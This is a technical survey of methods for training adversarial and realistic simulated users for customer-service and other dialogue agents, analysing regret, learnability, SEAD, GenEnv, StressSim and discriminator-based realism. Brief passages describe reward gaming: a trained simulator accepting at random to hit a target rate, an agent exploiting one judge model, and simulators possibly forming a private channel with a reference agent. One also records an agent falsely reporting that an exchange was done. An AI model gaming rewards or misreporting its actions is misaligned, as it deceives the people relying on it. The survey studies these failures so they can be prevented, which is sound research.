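Narayanan and colleagues' claim that the method needs no labelled data is true of the later training, where the program assigns the customer's problem and therefore already knows the right tool. But the agent first learned from supervised examples derived from Banking77, a collection of banking questions sorted by intent, and the reward relies on a table linking each of the 78 problems to a tool.

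### Five matches and a stopping rule

After this initial training, the researchers had the agent and the customer play a match of 180 conversations, 18 in each of ten scenarios. They left the fraud scenarios out of the agent's win rate and tracked them separately. Between matches, they trained one model and kept the other frozen. The schedule is meant to train whichever model is weaker, and in practice the two took turns.

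The model in training practised on transcripts from recent matches. Of these, 70% were its failures and 30% were its successes, which were included to keep it from forgetting what it already did well. A program cut each transcript at every point where the model had to act, and the model tried that move 16 times if it was the agent and 8 times if it was the customer. Each round lasted 80 training steps. If the customer had made some conversations impossible to win, this mix would have given the agent extra practice on them.

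| Match | Model trained since the last match | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.59 |
| 2 | Agent | 0.68 |
| 3 | Customer | 0.56 |
| 4 | Agent | 0.64 |
| 5 | Customer | 0.62 |

Each figure is an average over two runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Only one model changed between matches, so each difference measures the effect of one round of training. The agent's two rounds raised the figure by 0.09 and 0.08, and the customer's two rounds lowered it by 0.12 and 0.02. One would expect this pattern from two opponents adapting to each other. However, Narayanan and colleagues treat differences under about 0.10 as at most a hint of direction, and only the customer's first round produced a larger one.

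Training stops once the pair has played at least three matches, the agent has won at least 60% of conversations in two matches in a row, and its win rate has changed by no more than 0.05 in the latest match. If these conditions are never all met, training ends after eight matches. Training stopped under this rule at match 5, after win rates of 0.64 and 0.62.

The 0.05 limit is too small for such noisy figures. If 0.08 is the standard deviation between runs, two matches with the same true win rate would still differ by more than 0.05 about half the time, so when training stops depends largely on chance. The rule also doesn't distinguish between two reasons the win rate may have levelled off. The agent may have mastered the customer's tactics, or the customer may have stopped finding new ones.

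### What the agent gained

The researchers also compared the first and final agents on 12 fixed scenarios that they had kept out of training, again averaging over two runs:

| Measure | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tool | 75% | 100% |
| Passed on every criterion | 25% | 50% |
| Failed | 33% | 33% |
| Checked identity first | 58% | 83% |

A strict pass requires the right tool, an identity check at the start, a high enough reward and a clean ending. The rest of the conversations fell between a pass and a failure. The failure rate didn't change, but the first agent tended to hand customers to a human colleague when it should have filed a dispute or moved money. The final agent chose the right tool every time, and its failures came from procedural errors and poor conversation quality.

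With 12 scenarios, each 25-point gain is a difference of three scenarios. If three results changed by chance, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time. The perfect score for choosing tools also applies only to these fixed scenarios. In match 5, the same agent won just 62% of its conversations with the final customer.

The comparison can't show that the adversarial customer caused the gains. The final agent had two more rounds of reinforcement learning than the first, and the researchers didn't train another agent for as long with a frozen or cooperative customer. More training of any kind might have taught the final agent to check identity first and transfer fewer calls.

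### A new tactic, or a change in the sample?

Narayanan and colleagues also report that the customer invented a tactic, which they call "Contextual Camouflage". Instead of being vague, it buries the real request in convincing detail, such as the names of shops, amounts of money and the circumstances of a purchase. They attribute this to the reward alone, since nobody told the customer to do it. Their evidence is a manual count of how the customer opened about 50 conversations in each of four matches:

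| Opening message | Match 1, original customer | Match 2, original customer | Match 3, after one round | Match 5, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the request directly | 25 | 34 | 37 | 34 |
| Vague or indirect | 25 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| Emotional | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speaks as the bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest shift, from 25 direct openings to 34, came between matches 1 and 2, when the customer model had not been trained any further. Unless the new agent prompted different openings, the shift reflects which conversations the researchers happened to sample or how they classified them. The customer went through both of its training rounds between matches 2 and 5, but the counts of direct and vague openings were the same in those two matches.

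The categories don't measure detail either. A direct request can include many details or none, so we can infer little about camouflage from a rise in direct requests. The concealment term does seem to have been weak, since the customer still named its problem in about two-thirds of its openings. Narayanan and colleagues call camouflage a qualitative observation and propose counting names or measuring the length of the opening message in future.

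The main example looks more like a changed goal than a well-hidden request. The customer is supposed to dispute a duplicate charge but says, "I might have accidentally ordered two drinks", or that there may be some confusion over the payment. The customer doesn't name the merchant or the amount, and also weakens the case for a dispute, because someone who ordered two drinks owes for both. The agent hands the call to a human colleague, which the program counts as a mistake, although a careful bank employee might have done the same. In another example, the customer does name the merchant and the amount, and the final agent files the dispute correctly.

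The customer also sometimes started speaking as though it worked for the bank. The researchers told it more firmly that it was not the agent and must never offer to help, but they don't claim this would keep working under longer training. The zeros in the last row of the table cover only opening messages, so they don't rule out a change of role later in the call. Narayanan and colleagues think the proper fix is a reward for staying in role, but they haven't tested one.

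## Keeping difficult users solvable

An adversarial user simulator needs a constraint that stops it from earning reward by simulating users no agent could satisfy. RL-ADA had no such constraint. Researchers have tried comparing the agent with a stronger one, choosing users with whom the agent succeeds about half the time, and checking each conversation for unfair behaviour. Each approach excludes some impossible users but not all of them.

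### Regret

Regret compares how two agents do with the same user:

regret = reference agent's success rate − trained agent's success rate

The reference agent stands in for the best possible agent, which nobody has. Suppose one version of Mei Davis changes her mind after hearing both amounts, a second never says who she is, and a third gives her details and asks for the return:

| How Mei behaves | Trained agent | Reference agent | Reward for failure (1 − success) | Regret |
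|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Never identifies herself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Rewarding the simulator for the agent's regret gives it no reward when Mei never identifies herself and the highest reward when she changes her mind, which is the case the agent can learn the most from.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, built a training method called PAIRED on this idea. They tested it mainly on mazes, where a network called the adversary decides where to put the start, the goal and the walls. They call the agent in training the protagonist and the reference agent the antagonist. All three start untrained and repeat four steps:

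1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. A program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score.
4. Training updates the protagonist to reduce this difference, and the antagonist and the adversary to increase it.

If the adversary walls off the goal, the protagonist and antagonist both score zero and the adversary earns no reward. If it builds a maze that only the antagonist can solve, it earns reward until the protagonist learns to solve that maze too. The adversary then has to find another, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

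Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if the three reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly make their best response. If success and failure are also clearly distinct, and a single agent could succeed in every maze that has a solution, the protagonist will too. But training several networks against each other doesn't always reach an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't cover what happens before it does.

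On two hard mazes designed by a person, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of 50 attempts. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded when they failed managed 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. After the researchers lifted a limit on the adversary's strength, the one rewarded for failure drove the robot's score to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's kept the task possible.

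### When the reference agent misleads

Estimating regret accurately requires a capable reference agent. If neither agent can cope when Mei changes her mind, her estimated regret is zero and the simulator gets no reward for continuing to play her that way. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PAIRED's antagonist may get no learning signal, which makes the regret estimate poor. Training the antagonist properly for each new task also takes a lot of computation.

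Regret can also stay high because the reference agent has information that the agent in training cannot get. Suppose Mei's instruction includes a preference for the return, but the simulator never reveals it. A reference agent that has practised on this task might pick the return every time, while any other agent has to guess and is right half the time. Regret then stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls this regret stagnation. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) traces it to randomness and hidden information, which are both common in conversations with simulated users.

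PAIRED's formula can also overestimate regret when users behave randomly, because it uses the antagonist's best score. If a simulated user accepts or refuses with equal probability, whatever the agent says, both agents succeed half the time and the true regret is zero. But in eight attempts the antagonist will almost certainly succeed at least once, so its best score is 1. The protagonist's average is about 0.5, so the estimated regret is also about 0.5. Comparing the two agents' averages is safer when a language model plays the user.

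A simulated user also differs from a maze because it can react differently to each agent. A simulator that recognized the reference agent's style could help that agent and obstruct the other, producing a regret of 1 with a user who isn't difficult. In PAIRED's design, the antagonist and the adversary also share a reward, so an antagonist and a user simulator could develop a private language. Freezing the reference agent would stop it from learning such a language, but the simulator could still treat the two agents differently. A stronger safeguard is to fix the user's behaviour before the conversation starts, just as a maze is fixed before the agents enter it.

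### Estimating regret without a second agent

Later methods mostly dropped the antagonist. As *TRACED* (2025) explains, nobody knows the best possible score in a complex environment, so these methods estimate regret from the agent's own record. One estimate is the agent's best score so far on a task minus the score the agent currently expects. Another averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions.

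In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on 2,500 simulated robot navigation tasks, spread evenly from tasks the agent always failed to tasks it always completed. The estimates tracked the agent's success rate better than they tracked regret, so training kept returning to tasks the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted its own score poorly because it could see so little of its surroundings. An agent talking to a customer has the same difficulty, since it can't see the customer's instruction.

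They also tried choosing tasks by 1 − success, the same quantity as the simplest adversarial reward. When they sampled only solvable tasks, this did about as well as their best method. When they allowed unsolvable tasks, it did poorly because it prioritized them. Rewarding failure can therefore work well if something else guarantees that success is possible.

Their best method doesn't estimate regret at all. It ranks tasks by

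learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. This is zero for tasks the agent always fails or always completes, and highest at 50%. With the default settings, the program tries 5,000 random tasks, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability and draws half of the training tasks from them. It repeats the search after every 50 training updates. This did better than the regret-based methods in all four of the environments they tested.

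### Why a 50% success rate helps

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight are all failures (0.95⁸), while at a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% have identical outcomes (2 × 0.5⁸).

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, give a more general argument. In a basic policy-gradient method, the size of each update depends on the reward minus the expected reward, which is 1 − p after a success and −p after a failure. The average square of this quantity is

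p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

So the updates are largest, on average, when the agent's success rate p is 0.5. This isn't true of standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. Every group that contains both successes and failures then has an average squared advantage of 1, whatever the agent's success rate. A 50% target helps GRPO mainly by making these mixed groups more common, but they are common across a broad range of success rates. At any rate between 20% and 80%, at least 83% of groups of eight are mixed.

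The calculation assumes that success depends on what the agent did. A user who accepts at random half the time also produces a 50% success rate and almost always a mixed group, so GRPO will reinforce whatever the agent happened to say before each acceptance. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to environments without this randomness.

### SEAD

*SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies a target success rate to simulated customers. The paper comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, and its agent phones restaurant owners to persuade them to join a promotion. Each simulated owner starts the call with one of five levels of cooperation, one of four emotional states and one of six levels of trust, which makes 120 possible starting states. The program adds behaviours drawn from over 100,000 real conversations, such as worrying about the cost, losing attention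 or asking whether the caller is an AI.

SEAD splits the simulator in two. A profile controller chooses the owner's starting state and behaviours, and a role-player then plays that owner. The controller adapts during training, but the role-player is a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The agent starts from the same model. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The controller draws a batch of owners, at random in the first round, and removes duplicates and inconsistent profiles.
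2. The agent talks to each owner until the owner agrees or refuses, or the call reaches 15 turns.
3. GRPO updates the agent, with a reward of 1 if the owner agreed and 0 otherwise.
4. The program calculates how often the agent succeeded from each starting state, and the controller uses these completion rates to choose the next batch.

The chance of drawing a profile is proportional to

weight = 1 − |completion rate − 0.5|

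This favours owners who agree about half the time, but only mildly:

| Agent's success rate | Groups of eight with identical outcomes | Learnability, p(1 − p) | SEAD's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

SEAD still gives half the maximum weight to an owner who can never be persuaded. If 60 of the 120 starting states were impossible and the agent succeeded half the time from the other 60, a third of all calls would go to impossible owners. Weighting by learnability would give them no calls, but it would also exclude owners whom the agent could win over after more training. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to learnability. SEAD's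 milder weight lets the agent keep trying these owners, but it also wastes calls on the impossible ones.

SEAD's 14-billion-parameter agent persuaded 38.7% of simulated owners before training and 52.0% after practising with them. GPT-4o, which had a detailed prompt but no training on the task, persuaded 44.2%. The result shows that a small model can learn this task with few resources, but it doesn't show that the agent would persuade more real restaurant owners.

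The language model that plays the user also determines whether the call succeeded. SEAD has no independent check like τ-bench's database comparison, so an agent could earn full reward by finding words that make this particular model agree.

### What happened when SEAD's role-player learned

Dai and colleagues froze the role-player because training had made it ignore the agent. They report that it pushed the success rate toward 50% by accepting or refusing regardless of what the agent said. This is a form of collapse toward unrealistic difficulty. A target success rate isn't enough when the simulator can control the outcome, because a simulator that accepts at random half the time also meets a 50% target.

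Their ablation, which added the parts of the system one at a time, gives the best evidence for this choice:

| Version | Owners persuaded | Role-player's realism, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player trained, no profile controller | 35.2% | 3.3 |
| Role-player frozen, no profile controller | 47.7% | not compared here |
| Frozen, with profiles drawn at random | 50.2% | 4.7 |
| Frozen, with profiles chosen by completion rate | 52.0% | 4.7 |

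The first two versions differ only in whether the role-player was trained, and the agent scored 12.5 points lower when it was. That left the agent worse than before it had any training. Choosing profiles by completion rate instead of at random raised the score by only 1.8 points. SEAD is therefore much stronger evidence for freezing the role-player than for adapting the difficulty.

The evidence for how the role-player failed is less direct. A lower realism score from GPT-5.1 is consistent with the role-player ignoring the agent, but it could have other causes. A developer could test whether simulated users ignore the agent by pairing the same users with a good agent and a deliberately bad one. If both agents succeed equally often, the users aren't responding to what the agent does.

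### Training a task generator, and adjusting users by level

Guo and colleagues went further than SEAD and trained the simulator's weights towards a target success rate. GenEnv's simulator writes whole tasks, each with a reference answer or a checking program, and doesn't play a user during the conversation. It can't sabotage an attempt partway through, but it can write a bad task. The simulator and the agent both start as Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The simulator's reward for a batch of tasks is

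reward = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the share of tasks in the batch that the agent solved and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. The program trains the simulator to imitate its own earlier tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. It leaves out any batch with a success rate below 40% or above 60%, so impossible tasks contribute nothing to the simulator's training. A KL penalty also keeps the simulator close to its original version.

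The filter probably matters more than the formula, because every batch that passes it earns the simulator a reward between 0.90 and 1, even with β set to 10. The filter is also strict when batches are small. A batch of eight tasks would pass only with exactly four successes, which would happen just 27% of the time even if the true success rate were 50%.

In GenEnv, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 13.8% to around 50% and mostly stayed between 40% and 60%. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. The largest gains were on ALFWorld, which has household tasks described in text (14.2 to 54.5), and BFCL, which tests tool calls (7.0 to 41.8). The score on TravelPlanner rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. Most of these gains could come from extra practice of any kind, so the fairer comparison is with an untrained simulator that also wrote new tasks throughout.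 GenEnv beat it by 12.3%.

A developer can also adjust simulated users without training the simulator. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, raise the difficulty level when the agent's average reward passes an upper threshold and lower it when the reward drops below a lower one. At higher levels, the tasks need more tools and turns, the user is less expert and the first request is vaguer. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 39.88 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks before training and 46.38 after. When they kept the users at the hardest setting throughout training, it scored 32.75, which was worse than before training.

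Another result complicates what looks like strong evidence against starting with difficult users. When Tang and colleagues kept every part of the task at its hardest, including the users, the agent scored 41.50. Making only the users hard shouldn't lower the score more than making everything hard, so part of the difference may be chance. The adaptive version also used its least expert user only at the top level, 100 out of 100. The comparison may therefore reflect how often the agent met these users more than when it met them.

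### StressSim's checks on the conversation

Sharma and colleagues check the conversation because you can't tell from a success rate whether a simulated user was fair. Shim and colleagues ran the same kind of check on hand-written users, but StressSim has to check behaviour that nobody wrote in advance.

StressSim's simulated user has three parts. A goal tracker divides the private instruction into smaller goals and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner reads this list and the conversation, then decides what the user should say next, in what tone, whether to make a mistake and whether to end the conversation. A third component turns the plan into a message. The search for difficult users changes only the planner's instructions.

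A conversation is valid only if the user supplies every required fact and passes five more tests. The user has to sound natural, avoid contradicting herself, let the task make progress, avoid excessive repetition and keep trying to achieve her goal. Language models judge all six. The score for a conversation is then

score = −(share of the smaller goals completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation is invalid, otherwise 0)

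If the agent completes none of Mei's goals in a valid conversation, the score is 0, the highest possible. If it completes half of them, the score is −0.5. If Mei causes a total failure by never identifying herself, the score is −5. Because the score counts smaller goals, it rises as the search gets closer to a failure, even if the agent still completes most of the task.

StressSim searches separately for each task and agent:

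1. A language model writes several versions of the planner's instructions. They describe tactics and may not contain facts from the task.
2. Each version directs one conversation with the agent, and the program scores it.
3. The program selects the best valid versions. A language model reads what happened in their conversations and writes altered versions, for example ones that reveal a detail later.
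4. The program tests the new versions and keeps the best of the old and new ones.
5. After four rounds and 20 conversations in total, the highest-scoring version becomes the user for that task.

The share of goals completed can't exceed 1, so with any penalty above 1, every valid conversation outscores every invalid one. Penalties of 2, 5 and 10 should therefore all rank the versions in the same order. But Sharma and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 2 to 10 increased the share of valid first attempts from 90% to 98% and made the user less damaging. This may be chance, or the language model writing new versions may react to the scores it is given.

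### How much StressSim's users lowered success

Sharma and colleagues tested three agents on 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and from τ-bench's retail and airline domains. They collected five valid conversations per task and replaced invalid ones. The table gives pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, first with a standard simulated user and then with StressSim's:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 nano | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
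|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 0.532 → 0.168 | 0.820 → 0.384 | 0.916 → 0.620 |
| τ-bench retail | 0.076 → 0.000 | 0.320 → 0.000 | 0.320 → 0.100 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.200 → 0.072 | 0.244 → 0.076 |

Some of the failures are clearly the agent's fault. In one retail task, a customer asks to return a damaged office chair, then decides to exchange it and picks a replacement. GPT-5.4 nano tells her the exchange is done, but its tool call exchanges the chair for the same item. A competent agent would have entered the item number of the replacement she had just confirmed.

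The paper's tables support the abstract's claim that pass^4 fell by up to 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and up to 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The abstract also correctly states that goal preservation fell by at most 10%, since the largest drop in valid first attempts was from 100% to 92%. The introduction reports an average fall of 70% in task completion, but this matches the relative fall in pass^4, averaged over the eight combinations that didn't start at zero. The chance of success in a single conversation fell by an average of about 19% across all nine. Pass^4 magnifies a small loss of reliability because one failure in four attempts is enough to lower it.

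On MultiWOZ, Shim and colleagues' hand-written user who asks for unavailable services lowered scores more than StressSim's search did, bringing pass^4 down to 0.044, 0.208 and 0.160 for the three agents. This user passed the validity checks on the first attempt less often than StressSim with GPT-5.4 nano (80% compared with 96%) and Kimi K2.6 (84% compared with 94%). With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 98% and 100%, a difference of one conversation in 50. All the pass^4 scores count only valid conversations, so the hand-written user was harder for the agents even when it passed every check. On τ-bench, StressSim lowered scores at least as much as every hand-written user.

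Longer searches had mixed results. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on retail tasks, doubling the search budget from 10 to 20 conversations per task lowered pass^4 from 0.168 to 0.100. Doubling it again left pass^4 unchanged but lowered pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four attempts, from 0.668 to 0.568.

StressSim tests agents but doesn't train them, so these results don't show whether practising with its users would help. Instructions developed against one agent often worked poorly on another, so a developer would probably have to repeat the search as the agent changed during training. Each search would take 3,300 conversations for the 165 original τ-bench tasks, and ten searches would use as many as Zhao and colleagues' entire training run.

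### What each constraint lets through

Even in a valid conversation, the agent may have no way to succeed. StressSim checks the user's behaviour, but the task may be broken for another reason, as about a tenth of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks are. In about 8% of the instructions StressSim found for τ-bench, the user requests actions in an order where an early one could block a later one. This is fair if the agent could have asked about the user's other requests first, but not if the user would have concealed them.

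The table compares how the constraints treat six simulated users. Regret here means the true difference in average success, not PAIRED's estimate.

| Simulated user | Trained agent | Reference agent | Regret | Learnability | Validity checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes her mind after hearing the options | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 | Pass |
| Never identifies herself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
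| Behaves well, but the recorded answer is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Behaves well, but neither agent can help her yet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Accepts or refuses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | May pass |
| Speaks in riddles that the reference agent can solve | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 | Fail |

Regret and learnability do not rule out a simulated user who speaks in riddles, because both measure only success and some agent can help that user. Validity checks filter out this user but may miss one who decides at random, since each conversation can look reasonable on its own. The randomness shows only when agents of different ability do equally well with that user.

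None of the three can distinguish a user whose recorded answer is wrong from one whom neither agent can help yet. A user with a wrong answer should be removed from the training set, but one who is only too difficult for now may be what the agent needs later. To tell them apart, someone has to find a stronger agent that succeeds or work out a solution by hand.

A developer can save computation by applying the constraints in order. Validity checks need only the conversations that training already produces, and GRPO's groups provide a rough success rate for each user. The reference agent then has to talk only to valid users with whom every attempt failed, plus a sample of the others to check that they respond differently to a better agent.

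## Keeping difficult users realistic

A simulated user can be solvable and still be unlike any customer a company will ever serve, such as the shopper who speaks in riddles. StressSim's plausibility checks would filter her out. But because the checks evaluate each conversation separately, they would accept a Mei Davis who changes her mind after hearing both amounts, whether one in ten real shoppers does that or one in ten thousand. To get a realistic mix of users, a developer also has to weigh how difficult each user is against how common she is.

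### Weighing difficulty against how common a user is

Let h(u) be the probability that a human-like model gives to a user u, and q(u) the probability that the trained simulator gives to her. Let d(u) be her difficulty, such as the agent's failure rate with her. The simulator then maximizes

average difficulty − β × KL(q ‖ h) = Σᵤ q(u) d(u) − β Σᵤ q(u) log(q(u) / h(u))

The solution is

q*(u) = h(u) exp(d(u)/β) / Z

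where Z is the sum of h(u) exp(d(u)/β) over all users, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute q* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals q*.

Suppose there are three types of shopper:

| Type of shopper | Share of real shoppers | Agent's failure rate | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 | Share at β = 0.1 |
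|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives her details at once | 90% | 0.1 | 86% | 62% | 3% |
| Changes her mind | 9% | 0.4 | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Disputes every step | 1% | 0.9 | 2% | 17% | 92% |
| Average failure rate | 13.5% | | 15% | 30% | 85% |

At β = 0.1, the three weights before division by Z are 0.90 × e¹ = 2.4, 0.09 × e⁴ = 4.9 and 0.01 × e⁹ = 81. The rarest type therefore makes up almost the whole training set, even though the penalty for departing from real shoppers still applies. At β = 1, training hardly changes the mix.

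Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so this objective can raise the frequency of one user relative to another by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This limit is 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A developer who wants to cap the factor at 10 would need a β of at least 0.43.

The mix also changes as the agent learns. If its failure rate with shoppers who dispute every step falls from 0.9 to 0.2, their share at β = 0.1 drops from 92% to 1%, and shoppers who change their minds become the largest group, at 66%.

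Even with the penalty, users must be solvable. A shopper who never identifies herself has a failure rate of 1 however good the agent becomes. Even if only one shopper in 10,000 behaves this way, her weight at β = 0.1 is 2.2, almost the combined weight of all the ordinary shoppers. Measuring difficulty by regret avoids this problem because her regret is zero.

In practice, u is a whole conversation. The program can apply the penalty by subtracting β log(q/h) from the simulator's reward, where q and h are the probabilities that the two models give to the user's messages. Whether the penalty keeps users realistic depends on the model used to compute h. If that model is the usual copy of the starting model, and the starting model is an ordinary assistant, the penalty only keeps simulated users as articulate and cooperative as an assistant would make them.

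### Training on the user's side of the conversation

The most direct way to build a human-like model is to train it to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far, rather than the assistant's reply as an ordinary chatbot does. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced models trained this way, called user language models, or UserLMs. Because a UserLM assigns a probability to every message, it could serve directly as h.

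Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health support chatbot called Ash, has evidence that this kind of training matters. In *Adversarial Training for Failure-Sensitive User Simulation in Mental Health Dialogue Optimization*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate users, training it on up to 160,000 sessions with real users. They then had GPT-5 look for problems in the chatbot's messages, such as dismissive wording or invented facts. GPT-5 found problems in 3.02% of messages to real users, 3.07% to 3.31% of messages to the fine-tuned simulators, and 0.98% to 2.54% of messages to simulators that had only a prompt. The prompted simulators agreed too readily. About 40% of their messages committed to some healthy change, compared with about 15% of real users' messages.

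Fine-tuning has drawbacks too. As the training set grew from 40,000 to 160,000 sessions, the share of distinct words in a session fell from 0.430 to 0.382, further below the 0.483 of real users. The model had learned to use common phrases in place of unusual ones.

*MIMESIS* reports a different problem. Recorded messages show what people wrote but not why, so a model trained only on them mostly stops reasoning before it writes. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on users' messages lowered its score on the MISTAKES test from 60.7 to 25.7 and reduced the median number of words it wrote before answering from 540 to 56.

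### Three rounds against a discriminator

Zhu and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety with a discriminator, a second model that learns to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. They call this adversarial training, but the simulator is trained against the discriminator and receives no reward when the chatbot fails.

After each user message, the discriminator estimates the probability p that the session is real. The reward for message t is the change in the log-odds:

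rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

A message that raises the estimate from 50% to 80% earns 1.39, and one that lowers it from 80% to 50% loses the same amount. Each round has four steps:

1. The simulator holds conversations with the chatbot.
2. A new discriminator learns to separate those conversations from real ones.
3. At the messages with the highest and lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the program pairs the best with the worst. It keeps a pair only if one reward is positive and the other negative.
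4. The simulator trains to prefer the better message in each pair, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without further conversations.

Zhu and colleagues chose DPO because a simulator that trained continuously against one discriminator would learn to exploit its quirks.

After three rounds, the share of distinct words had recovered to 0.461. More usefully, across 14 versions of the chatbot whose problem rates with real users were known, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates rose from 0.528 before the first round to 0.818 after the second, then slipped to 0.781 after the third. The simulated mix of problems also moved closer to the real one, and the divergence between them fell from 0.671 to 0.148.

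The claims about fooling the discriminator are weaker. The paper says the discriminator's accuracy falls from near-perfect to near-random, but the overall accuracies it lists include 76.5% and 74.0%. Those two discriminators could barely tell simulated users from real ones after one message, when they were right about 53% of the time, but after 25 messages they were right 87.4% and 90.1% of the time.

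Zhu and colleagues also compared the simulator with a real trial of a change meant to reduce the chatbot's problems. They used a version of the simulator that had not yet been trained against a discriminator, and it predicted that the change would make all three chatbots worse. With real users, one chatbot's problem rate rose significantly, from 2.71% to 3.56%. Another's rose slightly and the third's fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues describe the predicted and real directions as consistent for all three chatbots, but they differ for the third.

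A discriminator could supply the KL penalty without a model of h. If it trains on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations and becomes as accurate as possible, its log-odds of a conversation being real equal log(h/q). The average of these log-odds over the simulator's conversations is −KL(q ‖ h), so adding β times the final log-odds to the agent's failure rate would give the objective derived above. Zhu and colleagues used only the realism term and left training the chatbot with reinforcement learning to future work.

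### Turing rewards

A person could answer the same message in many ways, so rewarding a simulator for reproducing the one recorded answer penalizes other plausible ones. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward the simulator for replies that a judge can't distinguish from the real person's.

The judge, a large Qwen3.5 model, sees the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies in random order. It gives a score s from 1 to 7. A score of 1 means that the real reply looks much more like the person's, 4 that the judge can't choose, and 7 that the simulated reply looks much more like it. The reward is

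r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 earns 0.5, and scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. Wang and colleagues cap the score at 5 so that the simulator earns no more for a large advantage over the real reply than for a slight one. A simulated reply shouldn't look much more human than a human's. When it does, the simulator has probably found something other than realism that the judge rewards, as they saw in early experiments.

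They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on conversations with chatbots and on Reddit discussions, and added a penalty for replies of unusual length. In a test with 360 people, each shown a real reply and a simulated one, participants picked the simulated reply as the real person's this often:

| Simulator | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
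| Rewarded for similarity to the recorded reply | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues treat the 57% as the best result for chatbot conversations, but their own cap implies a target of 50%, and the result exceeds that by more than the 5-point margin of error. People may have chosen simulated replies because these matched their idea of a chatbot user better than the real replies did. On Reddit, the Turing reward clearly outperformed fine-tuning but did not clearly outperform the similarity reward.

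These simulators had no goals. When Wang and colleagues tried them on task-oriented conversations, they measured how human the replies looked and how closely the replies resembled the recorded ones, but not whether the simulated users completed their tasks.

### Several rewards and whole conversations

Other methods combine several rewards. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to write a rationale before each reply, and rewards both the rationale and the reply to improve the simulator's reasoning and use of strategy. A task agent then trains with this simulator.

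*TRACER* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) compares whole conversations. The data come from a mobile application where customers talk to merchants' customer service agents, for example about health care or cars. Merchants want to get the customer's contact details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the customer's intent at every turn of each recorded conversation. The simulator must produce a rationale, an intent score and a message.

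One reward checks whether the simulated conversation ends with the same intent score as the recorded one. Another compares the full sequence of scores:

trajectory reward = η exp[−α (D + β |T* − T|) / T]

T and T* are the lengths of the recorded and simulated conversations, and η reduces the reward if the intent barely changes. α and β are weights, and this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. D is the dynamic time warping distance, which is the smallest total difference between the two sequences when either can be stretched but not reordered.

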